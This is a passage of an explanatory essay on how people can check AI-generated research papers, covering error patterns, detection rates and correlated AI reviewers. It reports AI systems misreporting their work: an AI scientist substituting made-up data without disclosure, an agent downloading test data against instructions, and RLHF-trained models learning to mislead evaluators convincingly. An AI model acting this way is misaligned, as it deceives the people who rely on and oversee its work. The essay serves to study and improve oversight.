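Schneier and Sanders (2025) argue in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes* that society has built its checks around human mistakes and will need new ones for AI. They point to casinos, which rotate dealers because people make mistakes when they repeat a task for too long, and to surgical teams, which count instruments because people sometimes leave them inside patients.

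They describe three differences between human and AI mistakes. People tend to make mistakes at the edge of their knowledge, while a language model's are spread more evenly across subjects. A person's mistakes come in clusters, so one calculus error suggests others, but a model's seem to come at random. And people who are out of their depth often say so, while a model's wrong answers can sound as confident as its right ones.

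Schneier and Sanders make this argument in an essay, not a measurement study, and later evidence supports only part of it. If all of it were true, checkers could no longer concentrate on the hard steps, treat one error as a reason to look for more nearby, or take a confident tone as a good sign.

The claim that AI errors don't cluster looks weakest. In *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, an experiment on mental health research, GPT-4o invented 6% of its citations on depression, 28% on binge eating disorder and 29% on body dysmorphic disorder. Researchers have written far more about depression than about the other two, so the model, like a person, did worse where it had less material to draw on. The systems in the First Proof tests also did best on problems that resembled published work. Errors can also cluster within papers, as MLR-Agent's fabricated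 claims did.

Schneier and Sanders also concede that some odd behaviour in AI models has human parallels. A small change in wording can change a model's answer, just as it can change how people answer an opinion poll.

Their point about confidence has held up better, at least in mathematics. Terence Tao, a Fields Medalist, said that flawed AI proofs often look perfect, according to The Decoder's *Math genius Terence Tao says that AI still can't "smell" bad math*. He said the errors are subtle but "really stupid" once spotted, and that no human would have made them. OpenAI (2026) reports that he later said AI can produce polished arguments that hide the weak step. If Tao is right, a checker may confirm such an error quickly after finding it, but the writing will not help them find it.

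### Faults that leave no trace in the paper

In experimental research, the fault may not be in the text. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested two AI scientist systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, which carry out a project from the initial idea to the written paper. Luo and colleagues invented a task in which a program must learn a hidden rule for sorting strings of coloured shapes, so neither system could have seen the answers in its training data. They looked for four pitfalls.

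The first was a poor choice of benchmarks, the standard datasets researchers use to compare methods. Each system had to choose four datasets from a list of 20. Agent Laboratory chose the first four on the list in 82% of the runs in which it made a choice, although Luo and colleagues shuffled the order each time. The AI Scientist v2 took 18% of its choices from the easiest group when it saw no earlier results, and 47% when it could see the best previous score on each dataset.

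The second pitfall was data leakage, in which a method learns from the test data that should measure it. Luo and colleagues secretly made 20% or 30% of the test labels wrong, so a method that had learned the true rule perfectly would score only 80% or 70%. Neither system let its method learn from the test data. But in 4 of its 20 runs, The AI Scientist v2 reported scores between 97% and 100%. It had replaced the supplied data with a smaller selection or with data it had made up, and its papers did not always disclose this. Agent Laboratory also replaced the data in two runs and disclosed it in neither. Its scores in those runs, 66% and 71%, would not have made a reader suspicious.

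Luo and colleagues also tested for metric misuse, choosing whichever measure of success makes the result look best. They gave the systems two equally valid measures and found no sign of deliberate misuse. The order in which the instructions listed the measures did influence what Agent Laboratory reported. When one measure came first, the system reported only that one in all 20 runs, and when the other came first, it reported both in 17 of 20. The AI Scientist v2 reported neither measure in 16 of its 40 runs.

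The last pitfall was post-hoc selection, which means running many experiments and reporting the one with the best test result. Luo and colleagues took sets of five experiments and swapped their test scores so that the experiment with the worst training results had the best test score. The AI Scientist v2 never chose that experiment before the swap but chose it 49% of the time afterwards. Agent Laboratory chose it 1% of the time before the swap and 10% afterwards.

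A human author might well have made some of these errors. People also favour easy benchmarks and report their best run, and reviewers know to ask about both. A person who substituted invented data without saying so would normally know this was misconduct. Choosing datasets by their place in a list is a more unusual error, and a reviewer would find no signs of self-interest in it.

Luo and colleagues tested whether another AI model, given instructions on what to look for, could find the pitfalls. For each pitfall, they assembled 200 projects, half with it and half without. They used naturally occurring cases where they had enough. Data leakage and metric misuse were rare or absent, so the researchers planted them by hand, for example by changing the code so that the training data included the test data and altering the logs to match. The model judged each project first from the paper alone,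 then from the paper, the code and the logs of each step.

| Pitfall | Caught from the paper alone | False alarms | Caught with logs and code | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor choice of benchmark | 67% | 52% | 87% | 42% |
| Data leakage | 47% | 56% | 83% | 22% |
| Metric misuse | 42% | 44% | 76% | 29% |
| Post-hoc selection | 32% | 25% | 67% | 27% |
| All four | 47% | 44% | 78% | 30% |

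The checker was right 51% of the time with only the paper, which is about chance, and 74% of the time with the logs and code. If 10% of the papers in a batch had one of these pitfalls, about 11% of the papers it flagged from the text alone would be faulty, barely more than in the batch as a whole. With the logs and code, about 22% of the flagged papers would be faulty.

Luo and colleagues did not test a human expert, who might have done better than this model. But even an expert who knows the pitfall can't see discarded experiments in a paper that doesn't mention them. The logs may also have made the planted faults unusually easy to find, because the team had written evidence of the faults into the logs. Logs would help less if an AI system's report, data and log all showed the same wrong result.

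### Good engineering with poor judgment

Experts can readily find AI errors when they know the question well. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) worked with researchers who had written two papers for NeurIPS but not yet made them public. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them, and the other was about detecting when new data differs from the data a model was built for. An AI agent running Claude Opus 4.8 was given each research question, along with six days and $3,000 of model credit, but could not see the original paper. For each question, one of the researchers who wrote the original paper then reviewed the agent's version.

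The agents did nearly all the engineering themselves. They ran hundreds of experiments, repaired rented machines that kept crashing, and wrote code to reproduce every result. Both reviewers were impressed by the literature reviews and found that the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own. Both still rejected the papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

David Africa, who reviewed the personas paper, called the experimental choices "bizarre" and thought the results came from choices made after the fact. The agent had apparently hand-picked the personality traits it studied, one of its measures might have been circular, and it barely justified the size of its training data. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the other paper, objected that the agent had tried a few signals from inside a model, found that they failed, and concluded that no such signal could work. He compared this to proving a general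 claim with an example. Both reviewers also complained about the writing, even though Kirgis and colleagues had already asked the agents to make it more accessible. Africa found that heavy hedging often obscured what the agent had done.

An inexperienced human researcher could have made any of these mistakes, but reviewers are less used to seeing them alongside careful code, many robustness checks and a broad literature review. A reviewer would normally take those strengths as a sign that the author had chosen sensible experiments too, but that inference would have been wrong for these agents.

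The two reviewers may have been harsher than usual, since they knew an AI had written the papers and had their own way of answering the question. They had also spent months on the question, which few reviewers of a sampled paper will have done. Because both papers were bad, the experiment can't show whether poor writing distinguishes bad AI-generated papers from good ones. A second run on one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol, produced similar failures.

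Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented results. The agents tended to start with ambitious claims and drop them when an experiment failed, often on too little evidence. The two older systems that Luo and colleagues tested had the opposite fault of favouring good test scores. A reviewer who had learned from the older systems to distrust impressive results might have trusted the newer agents' modest results too much.

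### A reversed condition that wasn't there

The case for relying on reviewers' familiar habits looks strongest for small mathematical errors. Reviewers know to check signs, inequalities and conditions, and a sign error forced OpenAI to withdraw three manuscripts in October 2026. In an earlier case, however, the same habit produced a false alarm.

On 1 August 2026 OpenAI published ten results in mathematics and theoretical computer science. One concerned games that players with quantum resources play many times in parallel. An early audit reported that a lemma in the proof had a condition the wrong way round. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) explain in *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* why they withdrew that objection. The lemma required the average chance of failure in the remaining games to exceed a threshold, and the typeset manuscript marked failure with a bar over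 one symbol. The software that extracted text from the PDF dropped the bar, so the auditors read a condition about success.

The proof did not contain the formula they objected to. Their objection was reasonable for the formula they saw, and could even have supported a counterexample to it. A signer who counted the reported error would have rejected a sound item, so a checker should compare any apparent error of this kind with the typeset original before recording it.

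Human authors sometimes state a theorem's conditions incorrectly. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026) describes translating a published proof in quantum complexity theory into Lean. The printed theorem required a quantity *k* to be at least *md*, but a later step needed at least 400*md*. The conclusion still held after the team corrected the conditions. Someone skimming for a reversed inequality would have missed this error, because only the constant was wrong.

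Sienicki and Sienicki examined 18 assessments of OpenAI's ten results and found no confirmed error in a main result that still stood. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the assessments varied in depth and both reviewers took part in the audit they were reviewing. For one chapter, a reviewer asked for major revisions because several steps were too compressed to check. Compressed steps would also be a warning sign in a human proof, and here they correctly showed where the checking was incomplete, though nobody has shown that the steps are wrong.

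### References to papers that do not exist

A made-up reference looks like a mistake that only an AI would make. In 2026, Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and his colleagues published an audit in *The Lancet* that covered nearly 2.5 million biomedical papers. Their software searched four databases for the works cited in 97.1 million references, all of which carried a PubMed identifier, a number that should lead to a record in a medical database. According to Practical Neurology's *Investigators Find Rising Rate of Fabricated Citations in Biomedical Literature* (2026), they found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. The share of papers with at least one fabricated reference rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026.

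The true rates are probably higher. The audit left out references without a PubMed identifier, and it measured how many of its flags were correct but not how many fabrications it missed. It also could not establish what caused the increase. The increase coincided with the spread of AI writing tools, but paper mills, which sell ready-made papers, and deliberate misconduct may account for some of it. Most of these papers may not be AI-generated research either, since an author can do the research and use a model only to write the reference list.

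People cited nonexistent papers before they had language models. *The phantom reference strikes again* (2019) describes a made-up reference that the publisher Elsevier had used to show authors its preferred format. It ended up in nearly 400 articles and conference papers because their authors had left it in or copied it. Since they all cited the same fake, anyone could find it with a single search. A careless person might cite a nonexistent paper this way, but an honest one would rarely invent it. A language model can invent a different one each time, often with real authors' names, a believable date and correct formatting.

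Fabricated citations can also include details that pass a quick check. In the GPT-4o experiment, the model fabricated 35 of 176 citations and supplied a DOI, a permanent link to a publication, for 33 of the 35. Of those links, 21 worked but led to unrelated articles. A checker who only confirmed that the links opened would have accepted nearly two thirds of the fabricated citations that had a DOI.

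Journals published these papers after peer review, so reviewers evidently did not look up every reference, even though they knew that a cited work might not exist. In one paper, 18 of the 30 references were fake, according to the University of Eastern Finland's *International AI-assisted audit finds fabricated references in nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical articles*. Publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers by the time of the audit. The affected papers include 28 clinical trials and 79 systematic reviews, which could influence treatment, according to Rock-Torcivia (2026) in *Analyses find thousands of scientific papers with AI-generated errors*.

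A fabricated reference is still a good reason to examine the rest of a paper, because it shows that nobody checked that reference before release. A clean reference list is much weaker evidence that the paper is sound, because a developer can use a program to remove every reference it can't find in a database, which does nothing to improve the argument.

### Which cues still work

Some AI text is easy to recognise. Rock-Torcivia describes published papers that still contained chatbot phrases such as "regenerate response". James Heathers, who investigates errors in published research, found the same few odd mistakes in about 200 papers, including "Kolmogorovor" for the mathematician Kolmogorov. He suspects that a paper mill sold variants of one paper. A repeated misspelling helps a checker find other papers from the same source, but most AI text has no such marks. In a 2023 study, researchers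 failed to recognise a third of the medical abstracts written by ChatGPT and wrongly attributed 14% of the human ones to it.

Recognising AI text would be of little use to the person signing off a batch that everyone knows is AI-generated. A leftover chatbot phrase shows that nobody read the page carefully before release, but not that the result is wrong.

Under the auditors' rule, a checker can still fail a paper if the writing is so bad that they can't work out what the system did. Good writing, tidy references and competent code are no longer reasons to read a paper less closely.

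The cues that remain most reliable are in the paper's argument. A conclusion much broader than the experiments, a choice of data with no stated reason, a perfect score on a noisy task and a proof step with no details are grounds for suspicion, whoever wrote the paper. AI systems make many of the errors that these cues point to. They get signs wrong and favour the best test result, and some of the mismatches that Chen and colleagues counted as fabrication were ordinary bugs. Reviewers can therefore still use what they know about how research goes wrong, but they need to apply it to the code and logs as well as to the paper.

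These cues take longer to check than the ones that have failed. A reader can notice clumsy prose within a minute, but has to follow the argument to see that a conclusion goes too far, and open the logs to learn that the system replaced the data. A signer who sets aside only enough time for the quick, selective reading that human papers used to get will either check fewer papers than planned or miss more of their faults.

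## Can the person who signs recognise an error when it is in front of them?

A checker can read a whole paper and still miss its faults, but the zero-error bound assumes the checker recognises every fault in the sample. If p is the share of faulty papers in the batch and s is the detection rate, the checker finds a fault in a randomly drawn paper with probability p × s, and finds none in a sample of n papers with probability (1 − ps)ⁿ. A sample with no detected faults therefore puts an upper limit on p × s, and the signer has to divide that limit by s to get a limit on p.

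| Detection rate | Highest error rate compatible with 59 clean papers | Clean papers needed to claim "under 5%" |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5% | 59 |
| 80% | 6% | 74 |
| 50% | 10% | 119 |
| 30% | 17% | 199 |
| 10% | 50% | 598 |

A detection rate of 30% is similar to that of medical reviewers, who noticed between a quarter and a third of the major errors that editors planted. Checking the 199 papers at one working day each would take one person about 40 weeks.

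A low detection rate also makes a pass weaker evidence that a single paper is sound. Suppose 10% of a batch is faulty and the checker catches 30% of faults. A paper that passes still has a 7.2% chance of being faulty, by the standard formula in *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals*.

### Correcting for false alarms

Checkers also object to sound papers, as the auditors of OpenAI's August proofs did when their software dropped a bar from a symbol. Let a be the share of sound papers that a checker wrongly flags. The share of all sampled papers that the checker flags, f, then has two parts:

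f = sp + a(1 − p)

Solving for p gives

p = (f − a) / (s − a)

Epidemiologists use this correction to estimate how many people have a disease when the test for it is sometimes wrong. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* derives it in the same way and writes the false-alarm rate as one minus the test's specificity.

Suppose a checker reads 200 randomly drawn papers and flags 24 of them, or 12%. If the checker catches half of all faults and wrongly flags 5% of sound papers, the estimated error rate is (0.12 − 0.05) / (0.5 − 0.05), or 15.6%, which is about 31 faulty papers. The checker caught about 16 of them, missed as many, and flagged about eight sound papers. If the same checker had flagged only ten papers, the estimate would be zero, because wrongly flagging 5% of 200 sound papers would also produce ten flags.

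The correction fails when a checker flags sound papers as often as faulty ones. The AI checker that Luo and colleagues tested came close to this when it worked from the paper alone. It would flag about 44% of a flawless batch and about 47% of an entirely faulty one. In a random sample of 59, chance can easily move the flagged share by 13 percentage points either way, so an assessor would learn almost nothing about the batch. With the logs and code, the checker would flag about 30% of a flawless batch and about 78% of an entirely faulty one, a large enough difference to tell a mostly sound batch from a mostly faulty one.

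A careful second look at each flagged paper can remove most false alarms. If it removes all of them, the formula shortens to p = f / s. The second look does not find faults in papers that nobody flagged.

The signer also needs to know s and a. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* notes that the correction requires unbiased estimates of accuracy for the use at hand, and *From case counts to probability sampling* adds that the accuracy must stay constant. A laboratory can measure a blood test's accuracy and apply the figure to thousands of patients, but a mathematician's detection rate depends on the subject, the time available and how the AI system writes, so a rate measured on one batch may be wrong for the next.

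### Errors the checker never recognises

A single detection rate can hide large differences between kinds of error. Suppose 40 papers in a batch of 1,000 contain a sign error, which the checker recognises 80% of the time. Another 100 rely on an invalid inference that the checker has never learned to question. If the checker reads the entire batch, they will find about 32 faulty papers and miss 108. A signer who had measured the checker's detection rate only on sign errors would divide the 3.2% of papers found faulty by 0.8 and conclude that 4% of the batch was faulty, when the true figure is 14%.

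For the invalid inference, s is 0, so a checker's chance of reporting no such error is (1 − 0)ⁿ = 1, however many papers they read. A second reader helps only if they know something the first doesn't.

### One hour with 36 planted errors

*DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest measurement of s for AI-generated research. DiscoveryAgent is an AI research system that saves every query, result and version of its code. Scientists can put questions about this record to an audit agent, an AI assistant that searches the record and points to the evidence.

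Queen and colleagues used the system to produce a paper on predicting the effects of protein mutations. A language model then proposed 75 ways to misrepresent the results. The team discarded duplicates, easy errors and errors that reviewers had almost no chance of finding in the time allowed, and planted the remaining 36. Eight machine-learning researchers each had one hour to find errors. Four received the paper and the code and could not use AI tools. The other four also received the saved record and the audit assistant.

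| | Paper and code only | With record and assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Findings per person | 5.25 | 8.25 |
| Planted errors found per person | 0.25 | 3.50 |
| Findings that matched a planted error | 1 of 21 | 14 of 33 |

The four unassisted reviewers found one planted error between them, a detection rate of 0.7%. If reviewers like these found no errors in a sample of 59 papers, that result would not rule out any error rate. The assisted reviewers found 9.7% of the planted errors. At that detection rate, finding no errors in 59 papers would rule out only error rates above about 51%. Both detection rates may understate how often reviewers would catch the error in a paper with only one, because these reviewers spent part of their hour writing up other findings. A checker with a full day would presumably also do better.

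The size of the benefit is very uncertain. Queen and colleagues report that assisted scientists found 14 times as many valid errors as unassisted ones, but the unassisted group found only one error, by one person. If a second unassisted reviewer had found one, the ratio would have been seven. The assisted group had both AI help and a fuller record, so the study can't separate their effects.

A second experiment suggests that the record matters a great deal. An AI auditor, working without a person, had to identify 25 altered claims among 50. The team scored it by F1, which combines the share of altered claims it caught with the share of claims it flagged that were actually altered. A perfect score is 1. The auditor scored 0.965 with DiscoveryAgent's record and 0.268 with only the report.

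All the planted errors misrepresented something in the code or the logs, so a reviewer who searched the right place could find a contradiction. A badly designed experiment that was honestly reported would leave no such contradiction. The assistant did help expose one natural fault by tracing some of the system's predictions to test data that the system had downloaded against instructions, but this fault had also left evidence in the record. The 9.7% is therefore a poor guide to how often reviewers would notice a bad choice of question or method.

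### Wrong answers that look right

The detection rate also depends on how convincing the faulty work is. Developers train many language models through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which makes a model more likely to give the kinds of answer that people rate highly. If raters can't tell a correct answer from a convincing wrong one, this training rewards both.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured how this affected evaluators. In one task, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. Evaluators, who could see the passage, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, a model wrote a program, and evaluators had ten minutes to test it. The team trained one version of the question-answering model with ratings of similar arguments and another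 with general ratings of chatbot answers.

The table shows how often evaluators accepted wrong outputs. The last two columns apply the resulting detection rates to a clean sample of 59.

| Task | Wrong outputs accepted before training | After training | Bound before | Bound after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, ratings of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% | 8% | 14% |
| Questions, general ratings | 46.7% | 70.2% | 9% | 17% |
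| Programs | 29.6% | 47.9% | 7% | 10% |

The models' answers became little or no more accurate, and the evaluators did not put in less effort. The trained model invented more believable evidence and contradicted itself less often. Its wrong programs were harder to read, but they could pass all three to five tests an evaluator wrote. The original model's wrong programs usually failed the first test. Wen and colleagues warned that developers who spot-check a few outputs could be misled in the same way.

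Later work has weakened the claim that ordinary training causes this. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the original study's code cut the passages so short that about 86% to 88% of the questions became impossible to answer. The program that scored the answers during training did not receive the passage at all. The model could therefore still learn to sound convincing, but it could hardly learn to answer correctly.

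When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full passages and switched to a newer model, training raised the model's accuracy from 49% to 72%, and they saw no sign that it was learning to exploit the scoring. They reran only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human study. They also accept that training on human approval can encourage models to mislead people. The original team told them it had limited the information deliberately, because real evaluators also lack the time to check everything.

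The 2024 figures are therefore poor evidence of how much RLHF usually misleads people, but they are still some evidence that the same people, working just as hard, can miss many more errors when a model has learned to look convincing without learning to be correct. A research system that attempts a problem beyond its ability may likewise produce work that is convincing but wrong if its training rewarded plausible papers. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) describes references in these terms. Someone has to check an answer that looks sourced to find out whether it is, and training on human preferences tends to skip this laborious step.

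Wen and colleagues also tested a detector that uses a model's internal activity to recognise faulty programs. It was nearly perfect on programs from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write faulty ones, but little better than guessing on the errors of Wen and colleagues' own model. A high detection rate for planted errors may likewise not hold for natural ones.

### Searching for something rare

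Errors are unusually common in studies that plant them. Someone checking a real batch may read for weeks without encountering one, and people miss a larger share of the things they search for when those things are rare. Wolfe and colleagues measured this low-prevalence effect in 2005 by asking people to search images for a target. The searchers missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

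Experts are also susceptible. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies that found the effect in trained radiologists and airport security staff, and calls it stubborn. Wolfe's group later tried seven remedies, including slower responses and pairs of searchers working together. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* recounts that only one helped searchers find more of the rare targets. That remedy gave people short bursts of images in which targets were common and told them how they had done, but they also raised more false alarms.

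Psychologists have offered several explanations for why people miss rare targets. People who seldom find a target may start to demand stronger evidence before reporting one, which is called a criterion shift. In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) examine this shift across many experiments. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) attribute most misses to wandering attention, based on an experiment with 60 people.

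Either explanation could apply to reading research. After fifty sound papers, a checker who is puzzled by a step may assume that they have misunderstood it. Nobody tells them about the faults they missed, so they get no warning that their standards have slipped. But a person searching an image can decide within seconds that nothing is there, while a mathematician checking a proof has to work through each step before accepting it. The parallel is probably closest for quick, repetitive checks, such as looking up references or comparing a table with the logs.

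Nobody in these experiments had to follow an argument, so a signer shouldn't use the 30% in a calculation about proofs. Even if it did apply, the rarity of errors would matter less than their difficulty. With 59 clean papers, a fall in the detection rate from 93% to 70% raises the bound only from 5.3% to 7.1%. But if AI systems make fewer errors, checkers may become worse at noticing those that remain, and a detection rate measured on papers full of planted errors will be too high.

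### Relying on the assistant

An AI assistant can help a checker detect more errors, but people also tend to accept a machine's advice with too little checking, which researchers call automation bias. Wen's question task gives a rough measure of this. Evaluators who read the trained model's arguments accepted 65% to 70% of its wrong answers, even though they had the passage to check against. Choosing between the two answers by coin toss would have meant accepting the wrong one half the time. However, the model got these questions wrong both before and after training, so they may have been difficult for people too, and evaluators had only three minutes to check a long passage.

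Some of the reviewers who used DiscoveryAgent's assistant questioned it. The assistant told one of them that the paper contained a numerical error, but withdrew the claim when the reviewer pointed to a figure that seemed to support the paper. A signer from another field might not know enough to read the figure as that reviewer did.

Nineteen of the 33 findings that the assisted reviewers submitted matched no planted error. Some may have been real faults in the paper, and others may have been false alarms that a reviewer accepted from the assistant. Queen and colleagues scored the findings only against the list of planted errors, so their counts don't show how often each happened.

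A better assistant's mistakes would be harder for a person to catch. Suppose 10% of the papers in a batch are faulty and an assistant catches 95% of those, with no false alarms. About one in 180 of the papers it passes is then faulty. A person who rereads those papers as a safeguard is looking for something very rare, after a long run of cases in which the assistant was right.

### Signing for a result one cannot follow

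Many signers will have to vouch for results in fields they don't know. Whether they can do so responsibly depends on what a signer has to be competent at.

The narrowest skill is checking a step, such as whether one line of a proof follows from the lines before it or whether the code does what the paper reports. Judging the whole is a different skill, which requires deciding whether the steps together answer the question and whether the question and the method made sense. A reader who could only check steps would have passed 63 of Aletheia's 200 answers to Erdős problems, although only 13 of those answered the question Erdős intended. David Africa and Viet Nguyen could see that well-engineered papers rested on poor experiments because they had spent months on the same questions.

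A journal editor may be unable to do either for a particular paper, but can judge whether someone else's check was adequate by choosing referees, reading their reports and deciding whether they looked at the right things.

There is a good case that signers need only be able to judge how well the work was checked. Partners in audit firms sign for work their staff did, and a project that combines genetics, statistics and software may have no member who understands every step. If signers had to follow everything themselves, much of the most useful research would go unsigned. An outsider can also ask many of the questions that matter, such as which parts the checkers skipped, how long they spent, whether they opened the code and how they performed on planted errors. A signer who knows nothing about proteins can see that DiscoveryAgent's four unassisted reviewers found one planted error in about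 four hours of combined work, and can conclude that their approval of the paper would mean very little.

The objection is that judging a check well requires some of the knowledge the signer lacks. Planted errors measure detection only for the kinds of error planted, and it takes an expert to notice that an important kind is missing. An outsider also can't settle a disagreement between experts. When the five mathematicians who graded one of Aletheia's proofs split four to one over a step, a signer who didn't know the mathematics could only have counted votes. A referee's report can also be convincing but wrong, particularly if a language model wrote it.

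Whether the signer must be able to recognise an error depends on what the signature claims. Someone who can judge how the check was done, but not the proofs themselves, can honestly sign a statement about the check: "Two number theorists read 59 randomly drawn proofs in full and found no errors. They had recognised half of the errors we planted in similar proofs. If more than about 10% of the batch contained errors of those kinds, and the theorists recognise natural errors as often as planted ones, the chance of their finding none would be less than one in twenty." To sign that a particular theorem is true, the signer needs at least one person who has judged the whole proof and is prepared to answer questions about it.

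For some AI-generated results, there may be no expert available to check them. The signer then has no check to judge and, under the auditors' rule, must count the result as faulty.

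## Can software and other AI systems check what people cannot?

A signer who can't find an expert can ask another AI system to review a paper, or run a program that checks it against fixed rules. Either can examine every paper in a batch, which would remove the need to sample if a pass reliably meant the paper was sound. But every checker misses some faults, and AI reviewers tend to miss the same ones.

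### Why ten clean reviews are not ten independent reviews

Suppose an AI reviewer misses half of all faulty papers. If ten such reviewers missed faults independently, only about one faulty paper in a thousand (0.5¹⁰) would get past all of them. But suppose a fifth of the faulty papers contain a kind of error that no current model recognises, and each reviewer independently misses 37.5% of the remaining faulty papers. Each reviewer still misses half of all faulty papers, but a fifth of them get past all ten reviewers.

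The table shows how this changes a paper's chance of being faulty if 10% of the batch is faulty and the reviewers never object to a sound paper.

| Clean reviews | Chance the paper is faulty, independent reviewers | With the shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.3% | 5.3% |
| 2 | 2.7% | 3.4% |
| 3 | 1.4% | 2.6% |
| 10 | 0.01% | 2.2% |

With the blind spot, the last seven reviews add almost nothing.

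Software engineers have tried to make critical programs more reliable by having several teams write the same program separately and comparing the outputs. This works best when the teams make different mistakes. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson found that independently written programs failed on the same inputs much more often than chance would explain. Language models may have even more in common than those programmers did, because developers train them on much of the same text.

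### How often different models make the same mistake

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used results from two public leaderboards to count how often two models picked the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
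| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42.3% | 12.7% |

The chance figures are based on the assumption that every wrong answer is equally tempting. Question writers often make one wrong answer more tempting than the others, so people who got these questions wrong would also tend to choose the same one. If the answer key is wrong, two models that both give the right answer are counted as sharing an error. The gap between the last two columns therefore overstates how much the models' reasoning has in common, though Kim and colleagues don't estimate by how much.

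On Helm, two models from the same company agreed on their errors only about 2 percentage points more often than two from different companies. Two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13 points more often than two average ones. On HuggingFace, sharing a company and sharing a basic design each added about 7 points to the agreement rate, and higher accuracy added about 5.

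Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a different measure and also found that better models make more similar mistakes. Accurate models agree often simply because they are both right, so the measure removes that part of their agreement:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Observed agreement is the chance that two models give the same answer if each picks according to the probabilities it assigns to the options. Expected agreement is how often two independent models of the same accuracy would agree. For example, two independent models that are 80% accurate on ten-option questions would agree 64.4% of the time. If they actually agree 80% of the time, κ is (0.80 − 0.644) / (1 − 0.644), or 0.44. A κ of 0 means the models agree only as often as independent ones would.

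Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. The more accurate models had higher κ. Question difficulty did not seem to explain this, because the models were only slightly more alike on harder questions.

They also had nine models grade written answers from 39 models without an answer key. All nine gave higher scores to models similar to themselves, even after the team adjusted for accuracy. One Qwen judge gave a small Qwen model 71% and a larger Llama model 67%, although the Llama model did better on the multiple-choice version of the test (51% against 41%). A judge is likely to mark a mistake as correct if it would make the same mistake itself. A signer who wants an AI system to review another system's papers should therefore consider how different the two systems are, as well as how accurate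 the reviewer is.

AI models also share errors outside multiple-choice tests. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked three older models, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, to estimate the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. By the formula for effective sample size, the three forecasts were equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones. Some of the correlation comes from the events themselves, since a surprising outcome makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction, but Spiro cites correlations of only 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

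None of these studies tested models on reviewing research, and most of the models are now old. The studies give a signer good reason not to assume that AI reviewers make errors independently, but they don't measure how often today's reviewers miss the same flaw in a proof.

### What agreement between reviewers can't reveal

The signer needs to know how often all the reviewers miss the same faulty paper, and knowing how alike each pair of reviewers is would still not be enough to work that out. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, apply the effective sample size formula to panels of AI judges. In the example with the blind spot, the correlation between any two reviewers' misses is 0.25, so by this formula ten reviewers are equivalent to about three independent ones. But 12.5% of faulty papers would get past all three independent reviewers, while 20% get past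 all ten. The two figures differ because the formula describes the precision of an average score.

Afrin and Shihab report that Chen (2026) proved more generally that correlations between pairs of models do not determine how often all the models fail together. A small example shows why. Two panels of three reviewers each examine four faulty papers.

| Faulty paper | Panel A: missed by | Panel B: missed by |
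|---|---|---|
| 1 | All three reviewers | Nobody |
| 2 | Reviewer 1 | Reviewers 1 and 2 |
| 3 | Reviewer 2 | Reviewers 1 and 3 |
| 4 | Reviewer 3 | Reviewers 2 and 3 |

In both panels, each reviewer misses two papers, and each pair of reviewers misses one paper in common. The misses of any two reviewers have zero correlation. Yet one faulty paper in four gets past every reviewer in panel A, while none gets past all of panel B.

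Reviewers' scores can't expose a shared error either. If every reviewer rates a paper one point too high, the scores match those that accurate reviewers would give a paper one point better. Afrin and Shihab prove that no analysis of the scores alone can tell these cases apart. The signer needs something from outside the panel, such as an expert's verdict on some of the papers or a result a computer can check exactly.

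### What an AI auditor caught

Early tests of AI reviewers on research papers went badly. On SPOT, a 2025 benchmark of errors serious enough to need a published correction, no model found more than 21.1% of the errors, and no more than 6.1% of any model's reports were right. These figures come from *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (Dong, 2026), a single-author preprint of 19 November that tested newer models on code, data and reported results.

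Dong used an auditing system called CrossAudit, in which the AI auditor must come from a different company than the AI author. Ordinary software checks whatever fixed rules can cover. In the first test, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote short programs, and Dong counted a program as faulty if it passed the tests its author had seen but failed a hidden set. The auditor, GPT-5.6 Terra, read each program eight times without seeing the hidden tests. Dong counted a program as flagged if, in any reading, the auditor found a fault serious enough to block it.

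| Material | Readings | Faulty items flagged | Clean items flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short programs | 8 | 30.0% of 110 | 16.0% of 150 |
| Short programs, three auditor models combined | 20 | 48.2% of 110 | 36.0% of 150 |
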